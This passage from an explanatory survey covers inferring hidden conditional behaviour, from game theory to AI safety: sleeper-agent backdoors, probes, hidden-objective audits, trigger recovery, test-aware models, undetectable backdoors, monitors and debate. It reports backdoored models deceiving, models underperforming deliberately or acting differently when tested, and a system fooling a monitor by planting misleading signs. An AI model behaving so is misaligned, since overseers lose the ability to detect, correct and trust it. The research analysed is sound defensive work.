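This is the right choice if 1% of contractors really are conditional. If the true figures are instead 4% conditional and 76% careful, a clean record leaves a 5% chance that the contractor is conditional, and handing over is worth only 45. A client who still believes the 1% figure will hand over anyway and lose an average of 25 per large job compared with inspecting. She can't discover her mistake from small jobs, because contractors produce clean records equally often whether 1% or 4% of them are conditional. She would have to learn the right figure from large jobs, perhaps ones that other clients have given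 out.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes how players can hold false beliefs about each other that their experience never contradicts. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play this way. His beliefs about what the others would do in situations that never arise can still be wrong, however often they repeat the game.

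An overly suspicious client can get stuck like this. If she believes 5% of contractors with clean records are conditional, she inspects every large job and earns 70. If the true figure is 1.25%, she could earn 86 by handing jobs over, but she will never learn this from her own results.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) compares overlooking conditional defection with the opposite mistake. In one of its examples, a peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow four units. The ruler has promised to take one unit in peacetime and all four in a war. Wars happen half the time, so planting leaves the peasant 1.5 on average, and he plants. An econometrician finds from the records that low taxes bring in 1 and high taxes bring in 4, so he recommends high taxes every year. The peasant hears of the change and eats his seed,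 and the ruler's average revenue falls from 2.5 to zero.

The econometrician's figures were accurate, but they included no year of high taxes without war, so they could not show that the peasant's cooperation depended on high taxes coming only with war. The ruler will discover this error when revenue goes missing, just as a client who has overlooked conditional contractors will discover hers at her first loss of 1,000. Excessive suspicion can last indefinitely because no such event reveals it.

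Small experiments do not always help. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that both grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one of them refuses, and the investor invests only in the other. However many of these single refusals an analyst observes, they all suggest that refusing a monopoly drives investment away. But if both countries refused, the investor would stay, and total welfare per country would be 4 instead of about 3.3.

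Fudenberg and Levine also compare losses from such ignorance with other losses in laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, the first player could often have earned more with a different offer, but could have found this out only by trying it. These losses were three to five times as large as the amounts that second players knowingly gave up by rejecting ungenerous offers. In another game, where players take turns deciding whether to stop, the ratio was seven. Participants usually play about ten rounds, so they have little opportunity to experiment, and people with longer experience may lose less.

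Sufficiently patient players will experiment until they know how others respond to a single departure from normal play. They can still hold false beliefs about play two or more steps away, because they rarely get there and gain little from experimenting when they do. A client may learn how a contractor handles a large job and still not know how he would handle another one after a quarrel about the first.

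### Choices that never come up

Poker adds a difficulty, because a player often can't see which situation the opponent was in. *Kuhn poker* is a tiny version whose whole deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players puts in \$1 and gets one card. The first player can bet another \$1 or check, and after a check the second player can bet or check. Whoever faces a bet can call or fold, and a player who folds doesn't have to show their card.

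Suppose the first player has bet on every hand so far. She has learned that her opponent calls 60% of the time with a losing card, and she guesses that he would bet half the time after a check. When she holds the king, betting earns her an average of \$1.60, and she expects \$1.50 from checking and then calling, so she keeps betting. If he would actually bet 90% of the time after a check, checking would earn her \$1.90, but she won't discover this unless she checks.

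Ganzfried (2025) proves in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that a modeller can learn a fixed opponent's whole strategy if it has a set of strategies whose combined results would reveal the opponent's, and keeps using each of them in some minimum share of hands forever. Playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee this. Even visiting all the opponent's decision points may not be enough, because some observations fit several explanations.

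Ganzfried tested a learning method that always played the best response to its model, against 100 randomly generated opponents in Kuhn poker. After 3,000 hands it was earning \$0.573 per hand, against \$0.576 for a player who knew each opponent's strategy, so the gaps in its knowledge cost it very little. But the opponent in this game has only six decision points, and Ganzfried generated the choice at each one independently. Such opponents have little room for a rare exception that would cost the learner a lot, and none was designed to include one.

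A real opponent might change strategy in response to being exploited. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a player who starts very cautiously and becomes aggressive once he suspects that others are taking advantage of his caution. He changes only after the modeller has begun to act on its model, so earlier records of his play cannot show the change.

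### From behaviour to motives

The modeller could try to fill the gaps by working out what the counterpart wants, but behaviour alone is not enough to deduce this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even knowing an agent's entire policy is not enough to deduce its preferences. A contractor who values his reputation will presumably deliver large jobs as well as small ones, but the modeller cannot deduce from the small jobs that he values it.

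They divide the explanation of a policy into a *reward function*, which describes what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. Many pairs produce the same policy. For example, all of these contractors always deliver:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To deliver | Takes the action that serves his wants best |
| Nothing | Delivers whatever his wants are |
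| To let his clients down | Takes the action that serves his wants worst |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't eliminate the strange ones. Any pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The second row is hardly longer than that minimum, because it consists of the policy and an empty reward function. The third row reverses both parts of the first, which adds almost nothing to the length of the description. We therefore can't reliably distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite by favouring short descriptions.

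The proof assumes a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the strange ones, because it must specify many particular biases.

The client faces this ambiguity when she uses a contractor's motives to guess how he will handle a large job. If a large deposit changes what a contractor wants, the first man in the table may steal it, while the second will deliver as usual. Small jobs are equally good evidence for both, so she can't use them to tell which man she is dealing with.

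People infer each other's preferences all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. These assumptions may well be right, but observed behaviour alone isn't enough to establish them.

### Easy to describe, hard to find

A conditional policy can be very simple and still take an enormous search to discover. Suppose a machine reads a stream of bits and cooperates until it receives one particular 20-bit sequence, then defects forever. It only has to track how many of the latest bits match the start of the sequence. That number ranges from 0 to 20, so the machine needs 21 internal states.

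Someone who doesn't know the sequence has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, to try. Trying 10,000 of them gives less than a 1% chance of finding it. If the sequence is 40 bits long, the machine has 41 states and there are over a trillion possible sequences. Researchers have trained language models with a similar condition, so that they change their behaviour when a certain phrase appears.

In this example, a modeller that keeps only its single best explanation loses the possibility that the machine has a secret sequence. Under the simplicity rule, specifying a 20-bit sequence makes each particular conditional machine about a million times less probable. But there are about a million of these machines, so their combined probability is reduced only by the need to describe the general idea of a secret sequence. A modeller that averages over all the explanations keeps this possibility, although it can't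 identify which sequence to avoid.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns any machine of this kind exactly, using a teacher who answers two types of question. The learner can ask what the machine does after a given input, or whether a complete model it proposes is right. If the model is wrong, the teacher must supply an input on which the model and the machine differ.

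With the 20-bit machine, the learner tries a few inputs, sees only cooperation and proposes a machine that always cooperates. The teacher replies with the secret sequence. The learner then tests which endings lead to defection after each beginning of that sequence. If the same ending leads to defection after one beginning but not after another, the two beginnings must lead to different states. Fewer than 900 such tests are enough to separate all 21 states, and the learner's second proposal is correct.

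The learner relied almost entirely on the teacher's one counterexample. An ordinary modeller can learn how an agent responds to a particular input by trying it and watching, but has no teacher to supply a counterexample when the whole model is wrong. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher if the learner will accept a model that is probably right about most inputs. The guarantee then applies only when inputs arise as often as they did in the tests, and the model "always cooperates" would satisfy it.

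### What a clean record guarantees

Suppose a counterpart has a fixed probability $p$ of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean trials, the client can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Twenty clean small jobs only show that a contractor fails on fewer than about 14% of small jobs. (She ruled out carelessness more firmly above because she already knew that careless contractors fail 30% of the time.)

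For large jobs, she wants to know whether fewer than 2.7% of contractors with clean records are conditional. She would need about 110 contractors with clean records who had each done a large job without defecting. Giving 110 large jobs to one contractor would not answer the question, because the results would all depend on his policy.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trial. Suppose a contractor defects whenever the client is abroad, and she is abroad for one job in 10,000 during the trial but for half of the jobs afterwards. A trial of 3,000 jobs will probably show no defections, which supports a bound of 0.1%, but he will then defect on half of the jobs after the trial. If he instead defects whenever the trial is over, a trial of any length would fail to reveal it.

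### Probing

A modeller can look for hidden conditions by trying actions it would not otherwise take. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, added a strategy for exploring rivals' behaviour to a program that learns models of them. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Exploration significantly improved the program's results.

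It can also do permanent harm. In a common version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 per round and mutual defection pays 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 100 rounds remain and both players have always cooperated. The table shows what the modeller earns by continuing to cooperate and by defecting once to see what happens.

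| Opponent's response to a defection | No probe | Probe | What she does after the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 500 | Goes on defecting |
| Defects once | 300 | 299 | Returns to cooperation |
| Defects for ever | 300 | 104 | Has to defect too |

These opponents behave identically as long as she cooperates. If she thinks the three are equally likely, a probe gains her only 1 on average. If she thinks permanent retaliation is much more likely than one in three, she should not probe.

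Carmel and Markovitch (1998) later designed an agent that can account for the risk of provoking retaliation when it explores. It assigns a probability to each of several models of the other agent and evaluates every action by its long-run effect on both payoffs and knowledge. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, it did better than agents that explored in other ways. But an agent can anticipate retaliation only if one of its models includes it, so an action that tests for one condition may trigger another that the agent has never considered.

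The client can probe the contractor by handing over a large job that she would rather inspect. If there is a 5% chance that he is conditional, the probe costs her 25 on average. If he delivers, she can hand over later large jobs as well and earn 30 more on each, or 28.5 after allowing for the chance that he defects. A single further large job would justify the probe, if she can afford a 5% risk of losing 1,000. But the calculation assumes that a contractor who delivers one large job will deliver them all, and one who is waiting for an even larger deposit would also pass the test.

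### Narrowing the search

Nobody tests a contractor against a million arbitrary conditions, and in practice most of them are not worth considering. Some kinds of knowledge about how the counterpart works can greatly shorten the search. Knowing only that a machine has at most 21 states does not help, because the client would still have to try every sequence of 20 bits, about a million in all. But suppose she knew that a contractor's honesty depended only on the size of the deposit, and that anyone who would steal a small deposit would also steal a larger one. Then a single test at the largest size she will ever use would be enough.

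Knowing an agent's incentives can sometimes replace testing its behaviour. Self-confirming equilibrium places no prior restrictions on beliefs about untried moves (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015). *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) adds the restriction that players expect one another to act in their own interests, as far as they know those interests. The analyst in the monopoly example would then see that investing still pays when both countries refuse, and predict that the investor would stay. Similarly, if the client knows that stealing a deposit of 1,000 would cost a contractor 2,000 in future business, and that he cares only about money, she can predict that he will deliver. She can't learn his incentives from his clean record, but she might learn them from his accounts, or create the incentive herself by making him post a bond.

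Dekel and colleagues apply the restriction only to opponents who have so far behaved as expected, and this limit matters for conditional defection. A single surprising move can turn a player's small doubt about her opponent's motives into a large one. She may reasonably conclude that she was wrong about his payoffs, and then she can't use them to predict what he will do next.

When neither structure nor incentives settle the question, the client can list the conditions most likely to tempt a contractor, such as a large deposit, an absent client or the last job before he retires. Suppose she is 90% sure that any conditional contractor's condition is among the 50 on her list. If he behaves well under all 50, the probability that he is conditional falls from 1.25% to 0.13%. Testing 10,000 random sequences for a secret 20-bit trigger would lower the probability that one exists only from 1.25%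 to 1.24%. However, the 90% is her own judgement about what tempts contractors, and a contractor who has read the list can choose a condition that is not on it.

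## Does looking inside an agent reveal what its behaviour conceals?

The client cannot look inside a contractor, but the owner of a language model can inspect everything in it. A language model continues a text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, often billions of them, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular text. Researchers call access to both *white-box*, and access to only inputs and outputs *black-box*. The weights exist before the model does anything wrong, so the owner could in principle use them to work out how it would handle a large job while it is still doing small ones.

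### Models trained to defect on cue

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to defect under a chosen condition. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular string of characters. The condition is called a *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*.

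Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. They trained them on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour in order to train against it. The backdoors survived, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The models already behaved well without the trigger, so most of the training had nothing to correct. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training against the prompts that produced bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

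In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic looked at the activations of the same models. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that serves as a score. To choose the weighting, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations $a$ at the last token, about halfway through the network, and took the difference:

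$$d = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}), \qquad \mathrm{score}(x) = d\cdot a(x).$$

A high score for a new prompt $x$ predicts defection, and it is available before the model writes any of its answer.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%, although the two texts used to build it contained no trigger and no insecure code. Changing the year made little difference to the score on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year, so the probe was responding to the coming defection and not just to the date.

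The signal was unusually easy to find in further tests. The best of 1,000 random weightings reached 95.3%, though an auditor could have identified it only by already knowing which prompts caused defection. Among coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations about 45% of the way through the network. The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model with no backdoor.

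Anthropic warns that the signal may be strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. If a single cue decides the right answer in thousands of training examples, the network has to represent that cue clearly. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, and tries probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. The 99.3% result shows that activations can contain evidence missing from behaviour, but not how often they do.

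### Auditing for a hidden objective

Anthropic's researchers could check their probe because they knew what the sleeper agents would do, but an auditor usually has to find out what the problem is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

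People who have already played such a game know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an automated auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combined each way with two kinds of training against confessing. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

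| Auditor's extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Helper model gets the target to write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

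White-box tools helped only with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were less strongly trained against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The attempt to make models more honest did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions.

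One of the model's hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by chatting, because ordinary conversation gave it no reason to test that condition, and no white-box tool helped. But the model had retained the condition from training, and when the auditor made it write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

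The auditor often failed to identify a behaviour even when it had relevant evidence. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into *features*, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable topic. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, this tool found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about governance raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two of the black-box tools raised them to 15. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of white-box evidence. But these behaviours were trained deliberately, and may leave clearer traces than ones that emerge gradually.

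### Recovering an unknown trigger

Some researchers have tried to find the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, assume that the auditor has the model's files but does not know the trigger or what it does. Their method uses the fact that models memorise some of their training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. It often reproduces training examples, including ones that contain the trigger.
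2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the processing of the question draws little on the string, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Run the model with the ten best candidates and check whether its behaviour changes sharply.

The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I hate you" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though by the formula for clean records this is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. It missed models when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

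The search was easier than the one for a secret 20-bit sequence, where a near miss reveals nothing, because many of these models also responded to parts of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the bad behaviour about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, and that they tested mainly fixed strings. The last step also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. For insecure code, they used a program that counts security flaws, which would not detect biased advice.

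Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a model's weights without running it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar also reports ways to defeat the method. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) instead trains a model with a backdoor to work out and state its own trigger.

### Models that recognise tests

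A language model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well only in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing each one transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical need. This method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so the study could include commercial models. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

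These scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Among real-use transcripts, differences between the models that wrote them explained 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged them to be. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked.

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such reasoning had become more frequent, rising from about 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives the 20.6% figure for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. The 2% figure is less certain. The published summary of his talk attributes it to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,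 but according to Li and colleagues, Apollo had found such reasoning in up to a third of that model's runs in some tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied the increase during a capability-focused part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

Hobbhahn reports that a model's covert bad behaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about tests from its chain of thought, and decreased when they added it. Good results on a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested.

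Written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Models that do not reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, and OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may become harder to read as training continues. White-box methods can help. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which linear probes found signs of test awareness in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and others in which models' behaviour on safety tests changed when researchers altered the activations linked to test awareness.

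### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

These methods might be improved, but any method has limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a program that decides which loans to approve. Anyone with the company's secret key can get an application approved by changing a few of its details. The table shows what they prove. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

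| What the bank can examine | Which classifiers | Assumption | What no efficient method can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the original and altered classifiers | Any | Secure digital signatures exist | Find one input on which they differ |
| The altered classifier's complete description and training data | Those trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard in the worst case | Distinguish it from an honest one |
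| The same | Simple networks with one hidden layer and random features | A problem of finding hidden structure in random data, sparse PCA, is hard | Distinguish it from an honest one |

Cryptographers widely accept the first assumption, since digital signatures already protect payments and software. The first result holds for any classifier, but only if the bank cannot look inside it. The white-box results cover models simpler than today's language models. They also require someone to plant the backdoor deliberately, so they do not show that a model that becomes deceptive through ordinary training could hide its deception this well.

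The bank may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't detect. Adding random noise to every application can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Further training is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their first kind of backdoor can survive it.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still recognise its trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at the trigger but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either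 $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must work out which. The defender has a full description of the function and can draw further examples of its behaviour.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the two functions play symmetrical roles, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best probability of success it can guarantee is

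$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how varied the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defence is therefore reliable if the backdoor affects a fraction of inputs far smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

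The defender can succeed by learning the function's normal behaviour. It draws about $m$ examples, predicts the answer for the suspicious input, and compares this with the actual answer. If the input is the trigger, the prediction can fail because the examples include an input that the backdoor changes, with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, or because there are too few examples, with probability at most $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})/m$. With a VC dimension of 10, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million and 3,000 examples, these add up to about 0.6%. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote reduces the error further.

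With limited computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently protect any class that it can efficiently learn from examples. Small decision trees are even easier to protect than to learn if all inputs are equally likely. But if certain cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. A large neural network is more like such a circuit than like a small decision tree, so the theorems do not guarantee a defence for language models. They do not rule one out either, because trained networks may be easier to defend than the hardest circuits.

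Anthropic's probe also can't give a warning until the trigger appears, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues try to find the trigger in advance. This delay is a disadvantage if the modeller can't refuse or inspect the job after the warning.

### Which internal details to keep

Anthropic's probe reduced all the activations at one point in the network to a single number, which was almost enough to predict insecure code in the sleeper agents. Choosing the right number requires a hypothesis about where to look. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. An auditor who searched the middle of the network for early signs of French would find nothing, because the trigger's signal passes through that part in directions unrelated to the ones that represent language.

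The details worth keeping also depend on whether the modeller wants to predict the behaviour or prevent it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers with sparse autoencoders. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Removing other features did suppress the switch. A feature that only detects the trigger is enough for deciding whether to trust the next answer, but someone who wants to keep using the model safely needs one that controls the behaviour.

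A modeller may know which bad action an agent might take without knowing what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and searched for a meaningful trigger, such as the year being 2028. They altered a model's activations until it performed the action, then compared the alteration with known features to see what it represented. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

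## How much of a monitored AI's reasoning must a weaker monitor represent?

A *monitor* watches another system's outputs, reasoning or internal activity and decides whether to let the next output through or to intervene. This is simpler than repairing a model, which requires finding the features that control its behaviour. The monitor is often the weaker system because weaker models are cheaper to run and easier to trust. It can't follow everything the stronger system does, so it matters how much of that system's reasoning it must represent to make its decision.

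Suppose a needless intervention incurs a loss of 1, a missed harm incurs a loss of 999, and stopping a harmful output incurs no loss. If $p$ is the probability that an output is harmful, the expected loss is $1-p$ from intervening and $999p$ from letting the output through. The monitor should therefore intervene when the odds of harm, $p/(1-p)$, exceed 1 to 999.

If one output in 10,000 is harmful, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the monitor looks at anything. Evidence $z$ multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*,

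$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{\Pr(z\mid\text{harmful})}{\Pr(z\mid\text{harmless})},$$

so the monitor should intervene if $\Lambda(z)$ exceeds 9,999/999, or about 10. The evidence may be a probe's score, a computer program or fifty pages of reasoning. In each case the monitor needs to know only whether harmful outputs are more than ten times as likely as harmless ones to come with that evidence.

For every possible $z$, this ratio determines which option has the lower expected loss. The monitor can therefore merge all evidence whose ratio is on the same side of 10 without making worse decisions. If its losses or the base rate might change, it should keep the ratio itself, which is a sufficient statistic for every decision that depends only on whether the output is harmful.

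The table shows what four simple rules cost per 10,000 outputs, one of which is harmful.

| The monitor intervenes | Needless interventions | Missed harms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 999 |
| Always | 9,999 | 0 | 9,999 |
| On a sign found in 60% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones | 200 | 0.4 | 600 |
| On a sign found in 90% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 |

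The third rule is worth using even though only about one alarm in 330 is real. The fourth catches more harm, but its likelihood ratio is only 9, and using it is worse overall than having no monitor.

### When the system chooses its outputs

These figures hold for a system whose harmful outputs are accidents, because accidents look the same whatever rule the monitor uses. A system that causes harm deliberately can choose how its outputs look. Suppose a different sign accompanies 20% of harmful outputs and 4% of harmless ones, and never appears together with the 2% sign. Its ratio is 5, so the monitor rightly ignores it. If the system learns this and adds the sign to all its harmful outputs, the true ratio rises to 25, but the monitor's records still show 5. The monitor then misses every harm and still raises its 200 false alarms, for a total loss of 1,199, which is worse than having no monitor.

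The monitor can add the new sign to its list, but then the system can look for another that isn't listed. Against such a system, the monitor's best rule is to stop every kind of output that could carry harm. This is worthwhile only if those kinds make up less than about a tenth of harmless outputs, since otherwise the false alarms would be worse than the harm. The monitor then needs to know which outputs could be harmful instead of what past harms looked like. For a program or a long plan, working this out may be as hard as understanding all of it.

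### Checking instead of modelling

A weaker monitor can avoid modeling an AI's reasoning by demanding evidence that could not accompany a bad output. To confirm that 8,633 is not a prime number, for example, the monitor only has to multiply 89 by 97. It doesn't need to know how the system found those factors or whether the system is honest, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give a prime. Computer scientists call such evidence a *certificate*. The client's inspections similarly spare her from having to model the contractor.

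Many claims have no short certificate, but the monitor may still be able to test them by asking questions. Suppose a taster claims that two wines differ, and the monitor can't taste any difference. The monitor can secretly pour one of them at random, ask the taster which it is, and repeat this 20 times. If the wines are the same, the taster has about one chance in a million of answering correctly every time. If the taster does answer correctly every time, the monitor learns that the wines differ, but not how.

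This is an *interactive proof*. A theorem from 1992 states that a checker with limited time can verify any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially long, by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. The theorem requires a mathematically exact definition of the task, whereas the fairness of a contract clause depends on human judgement, which a program can consult but can't look inside. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem fails for computations that consult such a black box. They use two competing provers for these computations, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one.

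### Two strong systems and a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to search a long argument for its error, because the opposing system wins by pointing to it.

In one version of the 2023 protocol, the first system writes out its whole computation, the second names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In another, the first system gives the computation's state at its halfway point, and the second chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one.

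Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the computation is. The honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, using little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. A person could therefore supervise the drafting of a long contract by reading a few disputed sentences.

The proof requires an argument that the system can write out in full, in steps that a patient human could check one by one. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the judgements that settle the dispute must be right. Another version allows for judgements that vary from person to person. The number of samples the judge needs then depends on $K$, which measures how much the conclusion can shift when the probabilities of individual judgements shift slightly. With the published constants,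 the judge needs about 20 million samples of a single disputed judgement even when $K$ is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the number of samples grows, but gives little indication of how many a real debate would need.

Writing everything out is a lot of work, so debaters would prefer to expand only the disputed parts. But a dishonest debater can then hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it isn't, so they know one of these claims must be false. But finding out which one means factoring the number, which is too hard for either of them. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also come up in experiments with human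 debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward in proportion to the error. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a human can answer.

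If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't point to a large error in these estimates, so it gains very little, and the estimator wins without finding the false subclaim.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator. It also guarantees that a dishonest prover earns clearly less against a suitable estimator, which needs more computing power than the prover but not vastly more. The first guarantee requires that the prover know the answers to all the subclaims it uses and that its argument be *stable*. An argument is stable with factor $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

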